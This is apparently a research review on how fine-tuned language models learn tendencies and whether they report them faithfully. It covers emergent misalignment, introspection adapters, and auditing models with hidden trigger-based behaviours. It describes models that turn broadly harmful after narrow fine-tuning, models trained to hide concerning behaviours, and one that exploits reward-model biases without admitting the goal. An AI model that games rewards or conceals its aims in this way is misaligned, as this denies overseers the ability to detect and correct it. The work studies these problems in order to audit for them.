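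Atkinson and colleagues applied the averaged version to adapters. They compared the model with its adapter fully on to the same model with the adapter at a lower strength β, and measured the difference between the two sets of output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. With β = 1 there is no difference, and the gradient is zero as well, so a gradient taken only at that point would give every part an importance of zero. They therefore used seven strengths, from 1/14 to 13/14. The score of an adapter output s is

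aₛ = Σₜ (1/7) Σₖ δₛₜₖ × gₛₜₖ,

where δₛₜₖ is what the adapter computes for output s at token t with the k-th strength, and gₛₜₖ is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the scaled addition.

The researchers calculated these scores once for decisions and once for reports, each time over 50 prompts. For decisions, they measured the divergence only where the model picks A or B, and for reports, only where it writes the digits and signs of the weights. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each adapter's two lists of scores, which they call attribution similarity. It is high if the same outputs contribute in similar proportions to both tasks.

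### Faithful and unfaithful adapters compared

For this comparison, the researchers needed many models that chose equally well but differed in how faithfully they reported. They froze the two Qwen3-32B checkpoints and trained a rank-2 adapter on each for only 24 steps, using a single new character. The two adapters in each pair shared the same character, data, settings and initial values. The checkpoints had already learned the general task, so the adapters mainly had to add the new character's preferences.

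The analysis included only pairs in which both models scored at least 0.9 on decision performance and gave usable reports at least 90% of the time. Faithfulness also had to be below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the late checkpoint. This left 32 pairs.

The average attribution similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The filters did not cause this gap, since the difference was still 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.33) in ten randomly selected, unfiltered pairs.

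The number of adapter strengths mattered more. The difference was 0.10 or less with one, two or three strengths, rose to 0.31 with four, and stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 up to the seven that the researchers used. A rough approximation with three or fewer strengths would therefore have missed most of the difference.

When summed by layer, the scores for reports peaked at layer 38 in both the faithful and unfaithful models. The scores for decisions also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. This fits the idea that a fixed mechanism produces the descriptions and can use preferences only if they are available at an early enough layer.

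The scores can't reliably show whether a single model is faithful, because scores within the faithful group vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The average unfaithful score is exactly one standard deviation below the faithful average. If the faithful scores were normally distributed, about one faithful model in six would score below the unfaithful average. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is weak evidence against faithfulness. They also suggest that some low-scoring faithful models might be correct confabulators, which give accurate reports through a mechanism unrelated to their choices.

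A more serious problem is that every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint, so any other difference between the checkpoints could have caused the gap. The researchers avoided this problem in one test by using only the early checkpoint. Its average faithfulness was low but varied between characters, so they tested whether it was higher for characters with higher attribution similarity. The correlation across the 100 characters was in the expected direction, at 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. However, attribution similarity explains only about 4% of the variation in faithfulness, and the researchers call the result no more than a sign of life.

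### Using the parts for one task on the other

Similar importance scores also don't guarantee that the same parts can do both jobs. Hanna and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 with two small sets of parts, one for naming the category of a word (diamonds are gems) and one for naming the country of a capital city. The overlap between the sets was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested each set on the other's task, using a similar scale where a score near 1 means the set reproduces the whole model's performance. The category set scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals set scored only 0.2 on the category task. They concluded that researchers should test the parts directly.

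Atkinson and colleagues ran such a test. They ranked the weight matrices of each small adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k and turned off the rest, and then gave the model the other task. They measured how much of the adapter's effect this restored with the formula

1 − D(full, k matrices) / D(full, no matrices),

where D is the KL divergence between two versions of the model. The result is 1 if the chosen matrices do everything the whole adapter does and 0 if they do nothing.

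Each adapter covers 448 matrices, seven in each of 64 layers. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer of them than unfaithful ones to restore the same fraction of the effect. Randomly chosen matrices also restored more of the effect in faithful adapters, so the two tasks seem to share more matrices in these adapters generally, beyond the few selected by the scores.

This is an intervention rather than an estimate, so it supports the shared-variable claim more directly than the attribution scores do. But each rank-2 matrix can push the activations in two independent directions, and one might affect the choices and the other the reports. The test also compares whole sets of output probabilities and doesn't check whether a model with a partly active adapter gives reports that match its own choices. A more specific test would reverse a single learned preference, such as Prometheus's dislike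 of noise, and check whether the reported weight for noise reversed while the other four weights stayed the same.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of switching on parts of a fine-tuned model, and used it to study how models retrieve new facts, such as who starred in an invented film. The original model received the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens. The experiments found that a model can add information about the film while it reads the actor's name, or retrieve the information at the last token before the answer. Using the fine-tuned weights at both places restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

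The second route relied partly on attention trained on questions of the same form, and partly on the MLP blocks of the final layers, which introduced the new fact. The unfaithful models similarly relied most on a late layer, layer 49, for their decisions. If a model retrieves a preference late, through a mechanism adapted to choosing between A and B, it might be unable to use that preference when it has to write down a weight. This is only an analogy, because Nief and colleagues did not study self-report.

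### From characters to the model's own tendencies

As in the original experiments, the model speaks for a character, whose name can serve as a label for the preferences. A model asked whether it is cautious or bold has no such label, so the delay might be longer.

It might also be shorter. The text a model learned from describes many cautious and bold people, so fine-tuning on gambles may only have to activate a concept the model already uses in descriptions. But that text doesn't specify how much Prometheus cares about the age of a hotel, and the adapter has to store 500 such numbers. Where the adapter stores information may matter much less for a tendency the model can already represent.

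The preferences are also unusually simple. A linear formula with five weights describes each one completely, so there is a correct set of numbers to report. A guest who ignores noise up to a certain level and refuses any noisier hotel also has a definite preference, but no single weight describes it. All the adapters were small additions to frozen models, and training that changes all of a model's weights might distribute a preference differently across the layers.

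Atkinson and colleagues don't explain why the preferences moved. They compare the late rise in faithfulness to grokking, in which a model first fits its training examples and only much later succeeds on new examples of the same task. Their model, however, succeeded late on a different task, which it had not been trained on. By checkpoint 1000 it already made most choices correctly, and nothing in the training examples rewarded it for storing the same preferences in earlier layers.

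## Why gradient descent might settle on one shared variable

Simple arithmetic, a proof about a toy model and measurements on larger models all give reasons to expect a model trained on examples of gambling to learn a single variable rather than separate habits for lotteries, jobs and surgery. Separate habits could also fit the examples, but none of them would help the model answer "Are you cautious or bold?"

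### How small pushes add up

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training adjusts a vector that is added to the model's activations. Each example's gradient pushes this vector by 0.1 in a direction shared by all examples, plus random noise of size 1 that is independent across examples. Over n examples, the shared pushes add up to 0.1n, while the noise partly cancels, so its sum grows only with √n.

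| Examples | Sum of the shared parts | Typical size of the summed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

A single push is almost entirely noise, but after 1,000 examples the total points mostly in the shared direction.

The same arithmetic favours a general tendency over separate habits. Suppose the 1,000 examples cover ten topics equally, and each topic also has its own direction, which gets a push of 0.1 from each of that topic's 100 examples and none from the others. Each of these directions accumulates 10, while the shared direction, which all 1,000 examples push, accumulates 100.

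The calculation assumes that the examples are consistent. If 600 of them showed gambles and 400 showed safe choices, the shared sum would be 20, less than the noise. It also assumes that the model already has a direction that helps on all the examples, as Wang and colleagues' hypothesis requires, and that the pushes are constant, though they shrink as the model learns.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) measured a push of this kind in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The paper studies emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf calculated the first training step that insecure code would cause and compared it with the change that would make harmful answers to unrelated questions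 more likely. The cosine similarity was about 0.02, which is small, but a random direction gave only 0.000003.

Little of this push was specific to bad intent. It was only about 7% stronger for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material, and harmless chat produced a slightly higher cosine than insecure code. So narrow examples push on unrelated behaviour from the first step, but most of the push seems to come from something all real text has in common, and Nadaf did not establish what that is.

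### A toy model that fills in a missing fact

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its training data consist of facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Alice speaks French". For some people the data include both facts, but for others, such as Raul, they include only the city. The test is whether the model can tell which language Raul speaks.

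The model has a single attention layer. In the simplest case, where attention is fixed, it scores each possible answer by adding two numbers from a table W, one for the person and one for the relation ("lives in" or "speaks"). Huang and colleagues trained two versions of the model. In the combined version, training adjusts the entries of W directly. In the factorised version, training adjusts two matrices, W_O and W_V, whose product W_O W_Vᵀ is W. If the two matrices are wide enough, both versions can represent the same tables.

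They nevertheless learned different things. One experiment used 80 people and 20 cities, each paired with a language. Each city had four residents, and the training data gave the language of only one of them. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised one also predicted the languages of the other 60 people.

The difference comes from what gradient descent does after the model gets every training answer right. It can still lower the loss by making all the scores larger, so the weights keep growing, and the outcome depends on the direction in which they grow. Huang and colleagues show that this direction corresponds to the smallest table that scores every correct training answer at least 1 higher than the alternatives. The two versions measure the table's size differently.

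The size of a table is its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) in the combined version and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) in the factorised version. The singular values measure the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the table. If every column is a multiple of the same column, there is only one pattern.

In a simplified case with two people, suppose the training data fix three entries at 1 and leave the fourth, x, free.

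| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0. The combined version therefore learns nothing about Raul's language. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is

√((1 − x)² + 4),

which is smallest when x = 1 and rises again for larger values. It is 2 at x = 1 and about 2.24 at x = 0. With x = 1, Raul's column is a copy of Alice's, and one pattern, "Paris and French", describes them both.

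The full proof shows that if each city has m₁ residents whose language is in the training data and m₂ whose language is not, the factorised version gives the correct language a lead of at least √(m₁/m₂), or 1 if that is smaller. In the experiment, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 3, so this minimum is about 0.58. The combined version gives the correct language no lead over the others. For the factorised version to produce a lead, the training data must include both the city and the language of at least one resident, but a few such residents are enough.

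For self-report, a pattern of choices takes the place of the city, and a self-description takes the place of the language. A model's pretraining text contains many characters who take risks and call themselves bold. Fine-tuning then adds a speaker whose choices are known but whose self-description is missing, as Raul's language was. The simplest way to fit those choices also supplies the self-description.

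This is only an analogy, since the toy model has one layer and is never asked about itself. The proof for the factorised version also assumes fixed attention, and it remains a conjecture that training always finds the smallest table. LoRA adapters are also products of two matrices, so they may have a similar bias. But the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch are not products and still changed self-descriptions, so factorisation can't be the whole explanation.

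### False associations

The nuclear norm is just as small when the two facts have no real connection. If the training data pair countries with programming languages at random, the factorised version will learn those pairs too. Huang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism therefore produces both correct generalisation and hallucination.

They tested this on five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 100 invented names. The training data gave both facts for 20 of the names and one fact for the other 80. The researchers then ranked the correct answer among ten candidates, with 0 as the best rank. For cities and their real languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For countries of birth and arbitrary programming languages, it was between 0.15 and 3.63. Ranking the five programming languages first, in random order, would give an average of 2, and four of the five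 models did better. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the learning rate that gave the best test result.

A model trained on gambles might therefore also call itself impulsive or dishonest, if the text it learned from links those traits with gambling. The same mechanism that leads it to correctly call itself bold could lead it to falsely call itself dishonest. Researchers could check for this by asking the model about traits that usually accompany the trained one but don't appear in its behaviour.

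### Narrow solutions cost more

*Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) compares the efficiency of general and narrow solutions in a 48-layer chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After training, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would also have fitted the training examples.

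To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's output probabilities on questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked much less well. Models became broadly misaligned even when only one sixth of the examples were bad advice, and with a smaller share they learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broad misalignment effectively.

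The researchers then compared narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They rescaled each one to a range of norms and measured its loss on the medical training examples. The narrow version usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general version's.

They also tested how well each version withstood noise. They replaced the trained vector or matrix x with

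x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random and perpendicular to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow version. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow versions of both the steering vector and the adapters turned back into general ones.

Despite its small norm, the general version changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow version did, even on medical questions. The model seems to be unusually sensitive to changes in that direction.

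Oddly, a generally misaligned model is better at giving bad medical advice than a model trained to be misaligned only on medical questions. A member of the team suggested in the comments that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. These failures can add a lot to the loss, because the loss on an answer with probability p is −ln p. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 98% of the questions but only 0.001 on the 2% it fails to recognise. Its average loss is higher, at 0.19, even though it gives the bad answer a higher probability on average.

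A commenter doubted this because models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. He suggested instead that a simple policy has fewer bad versions, so training finds a good one sooner. The team had not yet tested its own explanation.

Training did not always produce the general solution. Training repeatedly on only about four different examples could produce a narrowly misaligned rank-1 adapter, although it gave bad medical advice much less often. This fits the illustration with invented numbers, because repeating the same four examples repeats the same noise, so the shared part never becomes larger than the noise.

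Researchers could run a similar experiment on risk by training a model on gambles while penalising any change in how it describes itself. If choices and self-description share a variable, this model should need a larger norm, and its self-description should change once the penalty is removed. Turner and colleagues did not study self-description.

### How general the general solution is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that broad misalignment is less uniform than such results suggest. They used the original model's activations to measure each test question's distance from the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to receive more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

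The format of the training examples mattered as well as their subject. When the researchers rewrote chat examples as code, or code examples as requests for advice, without changing their content, broad misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The directions produced by different training sets were also not always similar. Those from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of different variables, but when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its answers became more harmful.

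These results suggest that fine-tuning can produce a variable that affects many kinds of choices but not all of them. A question about the model's character is quite different from a choice between two lotteries, so it may be far from the training examples. If that distance also matters for self-report, a model could gamble on every familiar kind of choice and still not describe itself as bold.

### Training as evidence about the speaker

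Another explanation is that each training example acts as evidence about who is speaking. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people before fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account of emergent misalignment in which fine-tuning shifts the model towards characters who would plausibly have written the training answers. For example, a malicious character is more likely to write insecure code than a competent assistant is.

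Bayes' rule gives a precise version of this idea. If h is a hypothesis about the speaker and D is the training data, then

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h).

Suppose a bold speaker gambles 90% of the time and a cautious one 30% of the time. Each gamble triples the odds that the speaker is bold, so if the odds start at 1 to 1,000, ten gambles raise them to 59 to 1. A third hypothesis, that the speaker is bold only about money, fits gambles about money as well as general boldness does. If all the examples are about money, the relative odds of these two hypotheses depend only on the prior P(h). Only examples about other subjects can rule out the narrower one.

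The predicted self-report then averages over the possible speakers:

P("bold" | D) = Σₕ P("bold" | h) × P(h | D).

On this reading, the model calls itself bold because bold speakers usually call themselves bold. If people who gamble usually called themselves sensible, the model should call itself sensible too. That report would be grounded, because the same weighting of speakers also drives the model's choices, but it would be unfaithful.

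The Bayesian reading also predicts that evidence from varied subjects will have more effect than the same amount of evidence about one subject. Nadaf found this for emergent misalignment, where spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment.

A further prediction is that the model already represents kinds of speaker before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an unmodified model the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as carefully cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences overlapped strongly across four subjects. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no such effect. Adding the shared directions to a model that had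 not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. However, removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally. All the results come from one model.

The intent implied by the training examples should matter too. Betley and colleagues found that insecure code largely stopped causing broad misalignment when the prompts presented it as material for a security course, since a well-meaning teacher might write the same code. Nadaf did not reproduce this in the answers of fine-tuned models. Models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for models trained on the plain version.

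Li and colleagues dispute the comparison of fine-tuning to a change of character. After fine-tuning, harmfulness depended on how far a question was from the training data, but it did not when a prompt told a model to play an evil character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. A model with this damage might describe its neighbour as bold, as well as itself.

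The Bayesian reading is better as a prediction of which solution training will favour than as a description of how training finds it, because gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule. The numbers in the example are not measurements.

### Why "I", and why late

None of this explains why the variable should attach to the model's own "I". A tendency could also become associated with multiple-choice questions, lotteries or text in general.

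In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched web text for passages linked to the internal features behind emergent misalignment and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those passages did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and replies made from the same content did. The form of the data therefore matters. The replies are written in the role the model plays when it answers a user, whereas the stories describe somebody else.

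Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a chat model has a default persona that influences its behaviour even when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, gives it another role. They trained 120 models on behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts. The further the prompt's persona was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

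Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the fine-tuned models' activations with the original model's. Behaviour that had spread widely depended more on activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, while behaviour that had stayed narrow depended more on activations at the system prompt. The marker comes before answers about lotteries and answers to "Are you cautious or bold?", so a change stored there could affect both. But it also comes before answers about a neighbour, so the result could explain why a tendency spreads to every reply, but not why the model would attribute it to itself in particular. The study also measured behaviour, not self-report.

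Adding up the pushes also doesn't explain why self-reports lagged behind choices in Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3-32B, though it is compatible with the delay. Every example also consistently pushes a late-layer direction that helps only with choosing between A and B, and the calculation gives no reason for training to favour an earlier direction that self-descriptions can use. Layer depth seems to affect how widely some behaviours spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that an unsafe persona spread more widely when training changed earlier layers than when it changed deeper ones, but depth made little difference to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

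The delay might arise because training first finds a solution that works only for the choices, then drifts towards a more efficient one that also supports self-report. Turner and colleagues' narrow versions similarly became general once the penalty was removed. The two checkpoints that Atkinson and colleagues compared could be used to test this explanation. If it is right, the later adapter should reach the same loss on the choices with a smaller norm and be more robust to noise.

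## Adapters trained to make models report what they learned

A model that has learned to gamble may not call itself bold when asked. It may have stored the tendency somewhere it cannot access when describing itself, as Atkinson and colleagues suggest for the early checkpoint of Qwen3-32B. Or it may be able to access the information but give stock phrases about being a helpful assistant instead. To find out which, researchers can train an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. If the adapter also works for tendencies absent from its own training, the information must come from the fine-tuned model.

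### One question for thousands of models

Goel, Kim and colleagues developed this approach in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a rank-1 adapter and its own hidden topic. One copy, for example, brought up the NBA when a prompt began with a certain code, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer "What topic were you trained on?" They tested it on the other 100, whose topics had not appeared in its training.

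A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For copies of Qwen3-4B, answers given with the adapter averaged 4.76. Without the adapter, another model guessed the topic from the copy's answer to the same question, and these guesses averaged 1.21. Every copy got the same question and the prompt contained nothing about the topic, so the correct answers could come only from the fine-tuned weights. The adapter also worked on copies whose own adapters had a higher rank. It worked on copies in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights too, though less well for Qwen3-4B.

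Another task was closer to out-of-context reasoning. Each copy learned to write news stories about one event, and a new adapter had to make that copy state the headline. The researchers kept the headline and any one-sentence rewording of it out of the stories. The average score was 4.22 with the adapter and 1.00 without it.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the code that switched on the hidden topic, but these failed for all 100 test copies of each of five models. The researchers tentatively suggest that these adapters failed because a model can recognise a code without being able to produce it.

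### A shared adapter for many behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, wanted a single adapter to work for many kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned 682 models, in eight categories, from the same original model. Some models had odd habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others played harmful roles or behaved strangely only after a trigger.

In the category closest to the gambling case, models follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The researchers had a language model rewrite these models' training answers to remove explicit mentions of the rule. Each fine-tuned model also had a correct first-person description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".

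The introspection adapter A then learned to produce these descriptions. Its training minimised the loss

L(A) = −E[ln p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)],

where M stands for the original weights, Δᵢ for the adapter that gives model i its behaviour, x for a question and y for the correct description. E is the average over models and questions. Gradient descent changed only A and left M and Δᵢ fixed.

The adapter A was the same for every model, and most of the questions were generic, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics, so only Δᵢ could show which description was correct. With 100 equally common behaviours, an adapter that ignored Δᵢ could do no better than give each description a probability of 1 in 100. The rule-following models are a partial exception because some of their questions described the task. A rule such as "the cheapest" is easier to guess when the question mentions buying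 a home.

A second stage of training aimed to reduce invented behaviours. The researchers had set aside 10% of the models, and they now used the adapter to generate descriptions for these. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10. The researchers then formed pairs in which the better description, y⁺, scored at least 7 and the worse one, y⁻, at least 2 points less. They also added the true descriptions as good examples and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as bad ones. On these pairs they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method whose loss is

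−ln σ(β[ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

Here p is the probability that the model currently assigns to a description, p₀ is the probability it assigned after the first stage, β is a constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as training makes the better description more likely relative to the worse one. Accuracy improved for the familiar categories and for unfamiliar models.

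### Accuracy and model size

To test the effect of model size, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three Qwen3 models, using only the first stage of training, and tested them on new behaviours from familiar categories. The share of answers that correctly described the model's behaviour rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it was below 10% at every size. The larger models may have done better because they store behaviours more clearly, or because they are better at putting them into words.

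These percentages depend on a lenient judge. It is instructed to accept "I have issues with response length" from a model that gives very long answers, even though the statement could also describe a model that gives very short ones. By the same standard, "I have an unusual attitude to risk" would count as correct for a model trained on gambles or one trained on safe choices. The scores therefore show that the adapter often identifies the subject of a behaviour, but not that it identifies the direction, as a self-report such as "bold" does.

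Training the adapter on more categories of behaviour also improved its accuracy. For the model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models that have concerning behaviours and have learned not to admit them, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

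The adapter for the larger Llama 3.3 70B did better on AuditBench, producing a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. But one correct answer among many is an easy standard to meet. If an uninformed guess matched the true behaviour 1% of the time, 100 guesses would include at least one match 63% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues note that the share of correct answers doesn't show whether an auditor would notice the behaviour among the false reports. In a more demanding test, an automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

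### Habits without the goal behind them

One test model bears directly on whether fine-tuning stores a single compact variable. It had learned during training to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers as it trains. It had 52 behaviours, all serving the goal of getting high scores. Over 100 questions, it described 16 of them with the introspection adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had never practised in training and had picked up by generalisation.

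The model never said it was trying to get high scores. If one variable for this goal drove all 52 behaviours, and the adapter could read it, we would expect the model to mention the goal in at least some answers. The result is only weak evidence that the model instead learned many separate habits, because the adapter had learned to report one concrete behaviour per model and had no practice naming a goal behind several, and because the model's training had discouraged it from disclosing the goal.

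### A separate adapter for each model

A shared adapter can work only if new models store their behaviours in much the same way as the models it was trained on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, published in July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter, called a Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), for each model they want to examine. They train it using the model and the examples the model was fine-tuned on, but no description of the behaviour.

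One of their models replies in French when a prompt contains a certain trigger. To find a direction for such a behaviour, they compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts Pᵢ with those on ordinary prompts Nᵢ:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)].

Here h stands for the activations at the last token of a prompt, just before the answer begins. When the trigger is present, these activations should already reflect that the model is about to write French. N is at most 500, and the method computes a separate v at each of eight layers.

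The adapter's training then minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting text. Kutsyk and Zieliński apply it to 37 general questions about the model's behaviour, each paired with the opening of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that…". None of the questions or openings mentions a particular behaviour. L_CE keeps the model answering in English and talking about itself.

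The penalty L_A pushes the activations towards v while the model answers. Each layer's penalty is max(0, η − cos(h, v)), with η = 0.2, and L_A is the average over the eight layers. At a given layer, a cosine similarity of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and the penalty is zero once the similarity reaches 0.2.

Pushing the model towards French may make it answer in French, when the aim is for it to say that it sometimes does. The penalty L_S is meant to prevent this. The researchers collected 168 pairs of answers with the same content, one describing a style in plain English, such as speaking in a certain language, and the other written in that style. They left French out of these pairs. They subtracted the average activations for the enacting answers from those for the describing answers to get a "describe, do not enact" direction s. The penalty is max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), where τ is a threshold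 for each layer, so it applies only when the activations h move too far towards enacting the style.

### How often the two kinds of adapter succeed

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both methods on seven fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour, and on one control model without any. They asked 100 general questions five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of its five answers described the behaviour. SAR detected all seven behaviours, although its success rate was only 13% for the hardest. Its average success rate over all eight models was 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter.

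The introspection adapter's results were hard to predict. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switches to French. When the researchers retrained the first model on the same data with a different adapter configuration, the introspection adapter's success rate on it fell from 100% to 10%. SAR stayed between 61% and 81% across the configurations tested. The shared introspection adapter's failure on a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks information about its behaviour, because the model may have stored that information in a form unlike those the adapter was trained on.

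When the introspection adapter failed completely, more than 95% of its answers named a specific behaviour that the model did not have, rather than being cautious or empty. Across all eight models, such answers made up 59% of the introspection adapter's total and 29% of SAR's. A language model judged the answers for this comparison. When independent raters labelled the answers, SAR reduced these hallucinations by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

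SAR sometimes described more than the specific examples in the training data. One model had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, such as naming Paris as the capital of Latvia, and under certain system prompts it also gave false answers to other questions. The judge classified 420 of 500 answers from SAR as describing a general tendency to say untrue things. The raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classified as general. If the same share applied here, about 126 of the 420 would remain. Anyone who read the trivia answers could also have guessed the general tendency, so this is weak evidence that the reports reflect what the model learned.

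In a better test, the researchers trained a new SAR adapter for each of five checkpoints from the French-switching model's fine-tuning. They measured how much more French the model produced with the trigger than without it, on a scale where 1 means a complete switch. At the first two checkpoints the difference was 0.00 and 0.26, and SAR succeeded on at most 8% of the questions. At the last three the difference was at least 0.70, and SAR succeeded on more than 50%. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the adapters can't merely have repeated them, but the test covered only one behaviour.

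### What the direction contributes

In another control, Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced v with a random direction. They applied the same random rotation to the directions for all eight layers, which preserved their lengths and the angles between them. The adapter then gave no correct reports in 500 answers. With the real direction, at the same point in training, 16.6% of answers were correct reports in English.

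The reports therefore depend on the direction of v, but how much it contributes is uncertain. With no push in any direction, 4.8% of the answers were still correct, so the random direction may have disrupted reports as well as failing to help them. The results also varied widely between similar settings. With η at 0.15 instead of 0.2, only 1.8% of the answers were correct, and with η at 0.3, 35.2% were.

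Adding v to the activations at inference, without training a reporting adapter, worked poorly. On the French-switching model, the only one tested this way, the best version succeeded on 8% of the questions, compared with 89% for SAR under the same scoring. Adding v at high strength at layer 28 made the model answer in French 99.8% of the time, but in one of those answers it denied having any unusual characteristics.

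So v could produce the behaviour without a report of it. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Bozoukov and colleagues, by contrast, single vectors changed both choices and self-descriptions. Their questions were often more specific, such as "risk or safety?", whereas the questions here were only about whether anything was unusual. The behaviour here also depended on a trigger, and the vectors of Wang and colleagues had failed with trigger-dependent behaviour too.

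### Whether the adapter reads the tendency or the model reports it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Like the predictive directions that Yap studied, it can succeed even if the model never uses the information. In the blog post *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language*, bigsnarfdude (2026) asks whether introspection adapters are "just activation probes wearing a natural language trench coat". If they are, they show that an outsider can decode a tendency, but not that the model could describe it unaided.

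An appendix to the earlier version of Goel and colleagues' paper, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), explains why the two readings are hard to separate. Adding weight changes in a different order gives the same result:

(M + Δ) + A = (M + A) + Δ.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's weights M by Δ, and an adapter A is added to make the model report what it learned. The resulting network can be written as (M + Δ) + A or as (M + A) + Δ. In the first reading, A gives the fine-tuned model the ability to describe itself. In the second, M + A is an interpreter, and Δ is the change it has to interpret. Both describe the same network with the same outputs, so the accuracy of its reports can't show which reading is better. Testing the adapter on new behaviours can't show this either, because a good probe also works on new cases. Which reading is better depends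 on how much A contributes to producing the reports.

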